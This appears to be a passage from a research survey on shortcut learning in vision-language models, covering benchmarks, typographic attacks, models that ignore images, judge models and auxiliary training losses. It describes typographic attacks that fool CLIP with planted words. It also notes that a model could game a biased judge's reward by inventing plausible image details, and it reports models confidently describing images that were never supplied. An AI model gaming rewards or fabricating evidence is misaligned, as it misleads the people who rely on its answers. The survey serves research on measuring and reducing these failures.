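| VSE++, MSCOCO | 42.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

Implicit feature modification helped CLIP more but did nothing for VSE++, possibly because CLIP already had other useful features before fine-tuning, while VSE++ had to learn them from scratch. Neither remedy came close to undoing the damage on MSCOCO.

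### Word order and relations

With ordinary captions, a model can take a subtler shortcut and treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the ARO benchmark to test for this. Given a picture, a model has to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Other questions swap the properties of two objects or shuffle the words of a caption.

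CLIP chose correctly in 63% of the tests of relations and 62% of the tests of properties, where guessing would give 50%. In the word-order tests, which offered five captions, it chose correctly 46% of the time on MSCOCO and 59% on Flickr30k.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then examined why models with this weakness still scored well on retrieval. When they shuffled the words in the captions, or cut the images into pieces and rearranged them, most models' scores fell only slightly. A normal collection contains few pairs of captions with the same words in different orders, so "horse", "eating" and "grass" are usually enough to find the right picture. Most training batches also contain few such pairs, so the researchers regard ignoring word order as a shortcut.

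The proposed remedy, NegCLIP, adds the missing comparisons to the batch. For each caption, a program creates a wrong version by swapping words or phrases, for instance so that the zebra eats the grass and the horse drinks the water. The model is trained to rate this version as less similar to the image than the true caption. The batch also includes images that closely resemble the originals. After fine-tuning on MSCOCO, NegCLIP scored 81% on relations, 71% on properties, and 86% and 91% on the two word-order tests, without a substantial loss on standard tasks.

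### Tests that need no picture

NegCLIP may have made these gains without learning to connect word order with the image. Grass does not eat horses, so a reader can reject that caption without seeing the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models, one that judges whether a statement is plausible and one that checks grammar. At least one of them beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing benchmark tasks.

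Hsieh and colleagues made a new test, SugarCrepe, in which a language model wrote fluent, plausible wrong captions. People removed any that were true of the picture. The researchers then selected examples so that plausibility and grammar scores no longer favoured the right caption. They concluded that earlier benchmarks had greatly overestimated the benefit of training with altered captions.

In a later comparison on SugarCrepe, reported in *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026), NegCLIP scored 83.4% and a CLIP model of the same size scored 78.6%. NegCLIP's gain was therefore 4.8 points, compared with 40 points on ARO's word-order test for MSCOCO. The flaw in the older tests casts doubt on the improvements more than on CLIP's original failure, since CLIP did badly even though the wording gave the answer away.

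Newer remedies show a similar pattern. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports improving on CLIP by 21.9% on ARO's word-order tests but by an average of 8.3% on SugarCrepe.

### Changing one detail in the picture

SugarCrepe changes only the caption, but Delisle and Perona also changed the picture, using an image generator to edit one detail at a time, such as the colour of a metal tin. Their benchmark has 1,776 pairs of pictures, and each picture has a matching caption. A model passes only if both correct image-caption pairs have a higher similarity than both incorrect ones. If the four similarities were in random order, it would pass 16.7% of the time.

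All 22 models with separate image and text encoders scored below that level. The best, a version of SigLIP 2, scored 13.9%, while MetaCLIP 2 scored 8.9% and an older CLIP model 4.4%. A model fails every time if the edit barely affects its scores and it matches both pictures to the same caption, so a score below chance doesn't necessarily mean that it matches the captions the wrong way round.

The models' scores depended on the type of edit. When one object changed colour, they passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the tests. When two objects exchanged colours, 21 of the 22 models passed at most 5.8%. The models could often detect that a colour was present but not tell which object had it, as one would expect from a model that treats captions as collections of words.

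NegCLIP, which was trained with altered captions, scored 7.0% on edited images, slightly better than the 4.4% of a CLIP model of the same size. Delisle and Perona conclude that training with altered captions does not carry over to edited images because another CLIP model scored 7.8%, but that model has a different architecture and training set.

More detailed captions may help more. DreamLIP, which learns from long generated descriptions and shorter parts of them, scored 13.7% overall and 18.6% on exchanged colours. *Long Story Short* (2025) likewise finds that understanding long captions helps a model understand how their parts combine, and vice versa. The encoders may also capture information that the matching score doesn't use. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates the failure in the comparison between image and text, not within either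 modality.

### Written words that override objects

In a typographic attack, someone adds a misleading word to a picture and the model names the word instead of the object. The attack grew out of work by Goh and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, describes units in CLIP that respond to both pictures and text. According to *multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's post about this work, one unit responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and handwritten words could also cause misclassification.

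In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested 99 image-text models on 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a handwritten note with an unrelated word on it. The models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. As a control, the researchers covered the word with a patch the same colour as the paper. The visible word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

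The table includes some of these models and several systems that connect an image encoder to a language model. All versions of LLaVA in the study use the CLIP encoder in the first row.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION | 98.5% | 74.7% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
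| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Training data made a large difference. Versions of one CLIP architecture trained on different datasets scored between 68.4% and 91.8% with the word visible. The results for LLaVA indicate that the encoder's output still contains information about the object when the word is present, because a larger language model could often identify it. Larger models were not consistently better, though, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion-parameter version.

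*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. An attention head is a component that gathers information from selected parts of the image. To find the heads that read text, the researchers identified those whose features responded to pictures with little in common except writing. They then reduced these heads' attention to the image. Across five CLIP models and four tests, this improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by no more than about 1%.

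The weakness also remains in systems built on these encoders. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applied a similar correction to the image encoders of several large vision-language models, and the models' answers to questions about pictures with misleading text improved substantially. Suppressing the ability to read can also be a drawback, because a question about a road sign or a chart may depend on the words.

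## Why do models with several inputs often rely on one?

A model can sometimes guess the answer to a question from its wording alone. For example, a model asked what colour the banana in a picture is can say "yellow" without using the picture and usually be right. Researchers call this a unimodal shortcut, which means answering from one modality when the task requires combining several.

A model that takes several modalities at once can learn to rely on one of them. For example, a model that answers questions about pictures receives the picture and the question together, and it can lower its loss by using either one. Training an encoder on paired data carries a different risk. CLIP's image encoder never receives the caption, so it has to extract something from the image to find the match, but that may be only a printed word. Many models that take several modalities contain an encoder like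 CLIP's, so they can have both problems.

### Information that exists only in the combination

Suppose a lamp is on in half of a set of videos, and a bell rings in half of them, independently of the lamp. The right answer for a video is "yes" if exactly one of the two happens, a rule called exclusive or (XOR).

| Lamp in the picture | Bell in the soundtrack | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| off | silent | no |
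| off | rings | yes |
| on | silent | yes |
| on | rings | no |

Someone who sees only the lamp has to guess, because the answer is "yes" in half of the videos with the lamp on and "no" in the other half. Someone who hears only the bell also has to guess. Each modality alone carries 0 bits of information about the answer, but together they carry 1 bit.

Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026), in *SynIB*, use a standard way of splitting up the information that two inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$:

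$$I(Y;X_1,X_2)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

Redundant information $R$ is available from either input. For example, a trumpet's presence may be both visible and audible. Unique information $U_1$ or $U_2$ is available from only one of them. Synergy $S$ is information available only from the inputs together, like the single bit in the example. Real tasks can contain synergy too. A harmless sentence printed on a harmless picture can make a hateful meme, and people often convey sarcasm through a mismatch between their words and tone of voice.

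Training encoders to match paired data does not target synergy. In the example, the lamp and the bell are independent, so neither helps identify which data are paired, and a matching loss does not reward the encoders for representing them. Kontras and colleagues likewise say that the agreement these losses reward is closer to redundancy than to synergy.

### How the easier input takes over

Suppose a model computes one score from the picture and one from the sound, and turns their sum into a probability. If the sound alone soon raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 95%, the part of the model that processes the picture then gets only a tenth of its initial gradient. This is gradient starvation between modalities, which researchers often call modality competition, after a 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues.

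An extra input can make a model worse. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2020), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that the best video classifier with one kind of input often beat a network trained on several. They attributed this partly to networks overfitting to different kinds of input at different rates.

Overfitting was also the cause in an experiment by Kontras and colleagues. They generated data in which the network could solve 45% of the examples from the first modality alone, 45% from either modality and 10% only from the combination. After ordinary training, the network was right on 94.4% of test examples overall but on only 50.1% of those that required the combination, which is chance level. Yet in training, examples of this kind had produced the largest gradients, and these did not conflict with the gradients from other examples. The network had memorised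 the training examples that required the combination, so its loss fell to zero on them but rose on new examples of the same kind.

This result does not rule out modality competition, because no example in these data contained both an easy cue and an XOR pattern, so no easy cue could make the network confident about the XOR examples before it had learned the rule. In a second experiment, every example followed the XOR rule, and one modality also carried a cue that predicted the label in training but not in the test. Once the cue was strong enough, test accuracy after ordinary training fell to chance. A network can fail to learn a combination because the examples that require it are rare, or because the same examples contain an easier cue.

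### Questions that give away the answer

Visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture, was an early case of models relying mainly on language. Goyal and colleagues (2017) and Agrawal and colleagues (2018), among others, found that models often relied on typical answers and quirks of the dataset instead of the visual evidence (as recounted in *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026). In response, Goyal and colleagues added similar pictures for which the same question had a different answer. Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the data so that the usual answers to each type of question differed between training and test.

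Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a formula that helps explain why balancing the answers works. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the picture and $A$ the answer. If the best possible model that ignores the picture has loss $L_{\text{text}}$, and the best model overall has loss $L_{\text{best}}$, then

$$L_{\text{text}}-L_{\text{best}}=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

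The right-hand side is the information the picture adds once the question is known. If the answer to a question is "yes" 90% of the time, a model that ignores the picture can reach a loss of 0.33, so using the picture can lower the loss by at most 0.33, even if the picture fully determines the answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, using the picture can lower the loss by up to 0.69.

Balancing also makes a test easier to interpret. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) pairs pictures for which the same question has opposite answers. Without the pictures, a model that always gives the same reply to the same question gets one of each pair right, and several models scored exactly 50%. With the pictures, GPT-4.1 mini gained about 30 percentage points, but a version of LLaVA gained only 3.7, too little to distinguish from no gain. Many later benchmarks are not balanced in this way.

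### The mirage study

In *Mirage*, a Stanford group (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept on average about 70 to 80% of their accuracy. The share ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

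The group also trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it did better than all the frontier models tested and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Because it had learned from over 570,000 questions from the same source, its success shows that the wording contains strong cues but doesn't show that other models used them.

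A separate test measured how often models notice that an image is missing. It consisted of 200 questions, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, with no image attached and nothing to tell the models it was missing. On average, the models confidently described visual details in over 60% of their answers. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses based on medical images that did not exist, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to answer. Melanoma and a severe type of heart attack were among the common diagnoses.

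### Are the benchmarks or the models at fault?

High accuracy without images shows that a benchmark contains shortcuts, but it doesn't show whether a model ignores images when it receives them. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images. The mirages are a failure of the models, because a reliable model would report that the image was missing.

The figure of 70 to 80% also includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses without them keeps 71% of its accuracy while knowing nothing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with

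$$\rho=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. A model with 3 billion parameters kept 83% of its accuracy on one benchmark and 85% on another. After the correction, the figures were 27% and 66%.

The following table shows the formula applied to the results that Asadi and colleagues report for GPT-5.1. The calculation assumes that guessing is right 25% of the time on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, and 20% of the time on the other two tests.

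| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |

Without the images, the model therefore kept about half of its advantage over guessing. This is less than the raw ratio suggests, but still a lot for tests of visual understanding.

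Guessing also affects the study's proposed solution. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23 to 26% of each benchmark. Three models guessing at random would eliminate about 49% of five-option questions. The remaining questions are also unrepresentative, because all three models answered them incorrectly without the image. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell to 15.4% on these questions, which is below chance. This could happen if the model often gave the same answer with the image as without it.

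Two later audits confirm that counts of questions answered correctly without the image need a baseline for chance. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from ten collections. Without the image, at least one model was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but at least one of five random guessers would have been right on 70%. On open-ended questions, where guessing rarely succeeds, at least one model was right on 17.5%. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined MMStar, whose makers had removed questions that text-only models could answer. A group of models did exactly as well without the image on 20.2% of the questions, though coincidence alone would produce 17.0%.

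### Tests of newer models

A newer model got a very different result on a different benchmark. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, on 522 tasks of intuitive visual reasoning. It scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. In three attempts without them, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time, so most of its successes without visual input were probably lucky. The model must have used the visual input for most of the tasks it solved when it had it. Since the tasks differ from those in the Stanford study, the result is better evidence that a benchmark can prevent text-only answers than that newer models have improved.

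Newer models do not reliably notice when an image is wrong or missing. Miah and colleagues gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, questions with the right picture, a black picture, or one of two kinds of unrelated picture. The models wrongly treated the picture as suitable in 57.3 to 75.0% of all cases. Three quarters of the pictures were unsuitable, so the models accepted about 76 to 100% of those. When the prompt also asked for a judgement on the picture, the stronger models corrected some of these errors.

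The results for GPT-5.5 in the audit by Ahmed and colleagues are harder to interpret. It gave an empty reply to 79% of questions without images and 38% of questions with them, so the empty replies are not clear evidence of caution.

### When words override a visible picture

*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when the picture and the text disagree, which removing the picture cannot show. The models have to fill in a missing word. In one example, the caption says that some women are playing a game on the beach. The text suggests volleyball, but the picture shows the women playing soccer and the men playing volleyball.

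The researchers selected cases in which a model's answer from the text alone was wrong, then compared those in which the model kept that answer after receiving the picture with those in which it corrected it. When four small models kept the wrong answer, they still recognised the relevant evidence, for instance that soccer was being played, in 64 to 93% of cases, depending on the model. But they rejected the false alternative, for instance that the women were playing volleyball, in only 16 to 30% of these cases, compared with 53 to 61% of the cases they corrected.

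The researchers conclude that expectations from language can override visual evidence that a model has recognised. A tendency to answer "yes" could explain part of the pattern, because the right answer was "yes" to the questions about the evidence and "no" to the questions about the false alternative. That tendency alone would not explain why the models rejected the alternative more often in the cases they corrected.

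### Penalising confidence when an input is missing

The Synergistic Information Bottleneck (SynIB), which Kontras and colleagues propose, follows from the definition of synergy. If the answer exists only in the combination, a model should become unsure when one input is missing. At each training step, SynIB therefore also runs the model with part of one modality replaced by noise, and adds a penalty for confidence:

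$$L=-\log q(y\mid x_1,x_2)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid\tilde{x}_1,x_2)\,\|\,r\big)$$

Here $q$ is the model's predicted distribution over answers, $\tilde{x}_1$ is the corrupted input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the prediction is from a fixed reference distribution $r$. If $r$ gives two answers equal probability, a prediction of 90% for one of them has a divergence of 0.37, while a prediction of 50% has a divergence of zero. The method applies the same penalty when the second modality is corrupted.

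The researchers compared two ways of choosing which features to corrupt. One picks features at random. The other trains a second network to find the smallest set of features that one modality needs to predict the answer on its own. SynIB keeps those features and corrupts the rest, so any confidence the model still has must come from those single-modality features.

On the artificial examples that require combining the inputs, ordinary training scored 50%, while SynIB scored 87% with random corruption and 89% with learned corruption. For real tasks, Kontras and colleagues measured accuracy on hard test examples, which every single-modality model had got wrong. With learned corruption, SynIB beat the best competing method on these examples by 3.0 percentage points for hateful memes, 3.6 for humour and 7.8 for sarcasm. Over the whole test sets, the differences were +0.3, −0.9 and +3.8 points.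 Methods that only balance how fast the model learns from each modality gave inconsistent gains on the hard examples.

Those hard examples are only a rough measure of synergy, because they may also include wrong labels or cues that the single-modality models failed to learn. In a more direct test, the researchers gave some videos of actors a soundtrack that expressed a contradictory emotion, and labelled these videos ironic. When there was one ironic video for every two ordinary ones, SynIB's F1 score for irony, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 21.7 out of 100, and the best earlier balancing method scored 17.6.

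The SynIB penalty also discourages a model from being confident without the picture, which could be a drawback when sound alone is enough for a correct answer. The small changes in overall accuracy suggest that this did limited harm on these tasks, but they do not show how the models would perform if a camera or microphone failed.

### Training models to decline

Ordinary training data contain no questions with missing or unrelated pictures, so the loss does not determine how a model should respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples. They first trained the connection between the image encoder and the language model to match each question with its picture. They then fine-tuned the language model on each question paired separately with the right picture, a black picture and two wrong pictures. The correct response to the black and wrong pictures was to decline.

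Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of unsuitable pictures that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from Alibaba, black pictures almost never produced one after training, but wrong pictures of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray, still did so 24% of the time. The share of suitable pictures the model declined to answer about also rose, from 2.6% to 14.8% on average.

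When matching questions with pictures was the only step, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate rose from 45% to 73%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right picture left the rate at 77%, so the improvement came from the examples with unsuitable pictures. The training had no clear effect on HallusionBench, a test of whether answers depend on the image. It taught models to recognise missing evidence, but there is little sign that it made them use a suitable picture more.

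### Swapping the picture and the sound

A more direct way to stop a model from using the wrong input is to make that input useless for predicting the answer. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) did this for omni-modal models, which take text, images and sound. A cello visible in a video is usually the instrument playing, so a model can answer a question about the sound by recognising the cello in the picture.

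To measure this, they took two videos with different answers to the same question and formed all four combinations of picture and sound. For each combination, they computed the margin, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The table illustrates the method with invented margins for the question "Is there a cello sound?"

| Picture | Sound | Right answer | Margin if the model uses both equally | Margin if it mostly uses the sound |
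|---|---|---|---|---|
| cello | cello | yes | 3 | 3 |
| cello | trumpet | no | 0 | −2 |
| trumpet | cello | yes | 0 | 2 |
| trumpet | trumpet | no | −3 | −3 |

The effect of the sound, $E_A$, is the average drop in the margin when a trumpet sound replaces the cello sound. The effect of the picture, $E_V$, is the average drop when a trumpet replaces the cello in the picture. The shortcut index is the picture's share of the total effect:

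$$\text{SI}=\frac{|E_V|}{|E_A|+|E_V|}$$

In the first column of margins, the sound and the picture each have an effect of 3, and the index is 0.5. In the second, the sound has an effect of 5, the picture has an effect of 1, and the index is 0.17. The ideal index for questions about sound is 0.

The Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6 model families had indices between about 0.4 and 0.6 on such questions, so the picture influenced their answers roughly as much as the sound did. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers it generates, had not changed this. On ordinary videos, an answer based on the picture earns the same reward as one based on the sound.

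DMC-Repair trains the model on the same kind of grid. For a question about sound, the right answer follows the sound in all four combinations, so the picture predicts it no better than chance. For a question about the picture, the roles are reversed. This extends the idea behind the balanced question-answering datasets from the question's wording to the other inputs.

On test questions that Ma and Lin had set aside, the repair lowered the index by 59.9%, from 0.559 to 0.224. Some improvement was likely, because the training loss acts directly on the margins used to compute the index. The model's written answers are a more independent test. When picture and sound conflicted, the share of answers that followed the sound rose by 13.7 percentage points, and by 18 points on a dataset of everyday videos that the model had not trained on.

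Both the conflicts and the labels mattered. When Ma and Lin removed one input during training instead of swapping it, or trained the model to report a mismatch, the index stayed about twice as high as with the full grid. The tests mostly used yes-or-no questions. The repaired model also still gave the picture some weight in cases where it should have given it none.

### Rewards that do not check the source

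Ma and Lin also tried six versions of reinforcement learning in place of the repair, and none removed the shortcut. Four of them used a judge model to score the model's own description of the picture and sound. Three of these increased the picture's effect, and the fourth gave no clear result. One judge rewarded visual detail more, awarding points for describing the picture about three times as often as for describing the sound. Reinforcement learning with swapped examples lowered the index by only 0.021.

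One of their checks suggests why rewards may work poorly here. Once a model had written out its reasoning, its final answer depended far more on that text than on the picture or sound, so swapping the inputs at that point had little effect. Reinforcement learning after the repair did not bring the shortcut back, and raised the share of answers that followed the sound by another 9 percentage points.

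Judge and reward models can also take unimodal shortcuts. A multimodal reward model scores answers about images, and developers use the scores to train other models. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues (2025), who found that such reward models generalise worse when they learn to rely on patterns in the text alone. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by shifting the training data towards examples that encourage multimodal understanding.

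Zou and colleagues tested general image-text models as judges that chose the better of two answers about an image. Removing the image barely changed how often the models agreed with human preferences. On one benchmark, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models and two benchmarks, the image added at most about 4 percentage points.

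The judges tended to prefer the answer with more detail and explanation. On the first benchmark, people also preferred that answer in 68% of cases, so a judge could score well without checking the answer against the image. When people preferred the less detailed answer, the four judges compared were 41 to 60 points less accurate. Some of these judges answered the question correctly when asked directly but chose the wrong answer when judging.

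Zou and colleagues' remedy is to have the judge correct both answers using the image, then compare the originals with the corrected version. This improved accuracy by up to 9.8%. Without this check, a model trained on the judge's scores could earn a higher reward by adding plausible details that are not in the image.

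## Can auxiliary objectives steer a network away from shortcuts?

A reward for the right answer does not depend on which input or feature the answer came from, and neither does an ordinary training loss. Developers can add a second loss that does. An auxiliary objective is a loss added to the main task's loss to influence what the network represents:

$$L=L_{\text{main}}+\lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

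The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. In the simplest arrangement, one encoder feeds two output layers. One might classify the animal in a picture, while the other predicts an auxiliary target, such as a sentence about the animal. Each loss trains the shared encoder and its own output layer.

An auxiliary target can make the encoder keep a core feature, but the main output layer still learns from the main loss alone and may go on using the shortcut.

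### Keeping a feature and using it

The earlier example with two features shows how this can happen. The shortcut had size 1, the core feature had size 0.2, and the training data contained no exceptions. Suppose an auxiliary loss makes the encoder represent the core feature at size $a$ instead. The main output layer is still a linear classifier trained on the same labels. Its maximum-margin weights are $a/(a^2+1)$ for the core feature and $1/(a^2+1)$ for the shortcut. When the two features conflict, its output in favour of the right answer is

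$$\frac{a^2-1}{a^2+1}$$

This is −0.92 for $a=0.2$, −0.6 for $a=0.5$, zero for $a=1$ and 0.6 for $a=2$. Raising the core feature from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore doesn't correct any answers. To correct them, either the auxiliary loss has to make the core feature larger than the shortcut, or training has to shrink the shortcut or stop the output layer from using it.

Whether an auxiliary target rewards the core feature at all depends on the data. Let $T$ be the target, $C$ the core feature and $S$ the shortcut feature. If the encoder already represents the shortcut, representing the core feature as well lowers the best possible auxiliary loss by

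$$I(T;C\mid S)$$

just as using a picture lowers the loss by the information it adds to the question. This term is zero if the shortcut already predicts the target perfectly or if the target has nothing to do with the core feature.

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cows and sheep, with cows usually on grass and sheep usually on rock. Suppose also that both animals face left or right equally often, whatever the scenery. The table gives the reduction in loss for three possible targets.

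| Auxiliary target | Scenery matches the animal in 95% of pictures | Scenery always matches |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the animal | 0.20 | 0 |
| Direction the animal faces | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Kind of ground | 0 | 0 |

An auxiliary objective that names the animal again adds no information beyond the main label. Predicting which way the animal faces is a better objective because the scenery does not reveal it, so the encoder has to represent the animal's outline. But the details that show direction may not be the ones that distinguish a cow from a sheep.

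### Predicting explanations

Language can supply targets that name the core feature. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents (programs that learn to act by earning rewards) in simulated rooms with four objects. An agent earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object. The other properties came in pairs, so the agent had to compare all four objects.

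Some agents also had to predict explanations. One kind of explanation described the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent, and another explained why a choice was right or wrong after the agent had made it. The agents did not need explanations during testing. In two-dimensional rooms, those trained with explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for those trained without them. In three-dimensional rooms, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, the latter close to chance.

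A further experiment tested shortcuts directly. During training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the reward which property mattered. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations chose the object with the unique colour in 55.4% of cases, the unique shape in 24.2% and the unique texture in 15.4%. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one property usually chose the object unique in that property, in 95.5% of cases for colour, 87.5% for shape and 86.2% for texture.

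The explanations meet the condition derived above. The odd object was always unique in all three properties, but colours and shapes were paired differently from room to room, so an object's colour did not reveal its shape. The agent therefore had to use shape to predict the word "triangle". No training signal required the part of the agent that chose actions to use shape, yet its choices changed. This suggests that making a feature prominent in the representation can be enough to change behaviour, though each condition had only three training runs.

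The same experiment shows the danger of wrong explanations. If the designers had intended the agent to use shape, explanations that mentioned colour would have strengthened the shortcut. Explanations picked at random, without regard to the room, had no benefit. When the explanations fitted the room but not the agent's behaviour, the agent learned the basic two-dimensional task more slowly.

They did not teach the agents a harder task at all. In that task, agents could change an object's colour, shape or texture and had three trials to find out which property earned the reward, followed by a fourth trial that counted ten times as much. Agents succeeded in 90.5% of these episodes with proper explanations, compared with 24.6% without them. Giving agents the explanations as input did not help, and it interfered with learning to predict them, presumably because an agent could copy the text.

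A program with access to the right answer generated every explanation, so in the experiment with conflicting properties, the explanations gave the agents information about the designers' intention that the rewards did not contain. In other settings, people might have to write the explanations. Explanations also made no difference when only the easiest properties, position and colour, ever mattered.

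### Side tasks without labels

Self-supervised side tasks avoid this work by taking their targets from the input itself. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) rotated each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained an extra output layer to predict the rotation, giving this loss a weight of 0.5. They argue that a zebra's stripes may be enough to recognise it but do not show whether it is upside down, so the network must represent shape to predict the rotation.

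On CIFAR-10, the side task raised ordinary accuracy only from 94.7% to 95.5%, but it raised average accuracy on images with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions from 72.3% to 76.9%. Accuracy rose by 11.4 points on one kind of blur and 11.6 points on one kind of noise, and fell slightly on JPEG compression. The side task also helped against adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to mislead the network. In networks already trained to resist these attacks, accuracy under attack rose from 44.8% to 50.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

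These tests show greater robustness to damaged images, but none reverses or removes a cue that predicted the class in training. Better results on blurred images would be consistent with the network relying less on texture and more on shape, but they do not establish that it does.

Rotation prediction can also have its own shortcut. In a photograph of a cow in a meadow, the grass is usually at the bottom, so a network can recognise the rotation from the position of the grass without representing the cow. The side task may therefore strengthen the feature that the main task should ignore. Matching altered copies of an image, another common side task, has a similar weakness, as Robinson and colleagues found with colour.

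Reconstructing the whole image might seem safer, because the target contains the core feature. *Reconstructive Visual Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds such a loss to multimodal language models, which normally learn only from errors in their text answers. The loss is meant to preserve the many image details that text leaves out. The model has to help recover a compressed representation of the image from a noisy version. The researchers chose this over predicting exact pixel values because neighbouring parts of an image contain much the same information. They report consistent improvements with different image encoders and language models.

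Latent target decoding uses a similar idea for captions. In both cases, the target includes everything in the input, so encoding the shortcut feature also lowers the loss. Grass may even affect the loss more than the cow does, because it covers more of the picture. A reconstruction loss could help a model that ignores the image altogether, but it does not teach the model which parts of the image to rely on. Better overall performance does not show whether the model relies less on a shortcut.

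The experiments with agents support this doubt. In Lampinen and colleagues' main comparison, all the two-dimensional agents had to reconstruct their images, including those that reached only 61.9%. Agents that predicted explanations without reconstructing images still did well. A short explanation contains much less information than a full reconstruction, but it focuses on what matters for the task.

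### Penalising irrelevant regions

Developers who know which parts of an input are irrelevant can penalise the network's sensitivity to them. This acts on the main answer itself and not on a separate output layer. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input value changed slightly. For example $n$ and input value $d$, the mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the value should not matter and 0 otherwise. The loss is

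$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The first term rewards right answers, the second penalises sensitivity to the masked values, and the third keeps the parameters small.

In a two-class linear model, the gradient inside the brackets is $(1-2p)w_s$ for the shortcut feature, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class and $w_s$ is the shortcut's weight. As the model becomes confident, the penalty approaches $\lambda_1 w_s^2$ per example, so a confident model can avoid it only by giving the shortcut almost no weight. This works even if the shortcut predicts the label correctly in every training example.

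Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner, whose shade revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. Ordinary training gave 55% accuracy on the test digits. With a penalty on the squares, accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares.

Another experiment used tiny images that two different rules could classify perfectly. With ordinary training, the network always learned the same rule. Masking the pixels this rule used made the network learn the other one, and 50 masked examples (0.2% of the data) were enough if every training batch included some.

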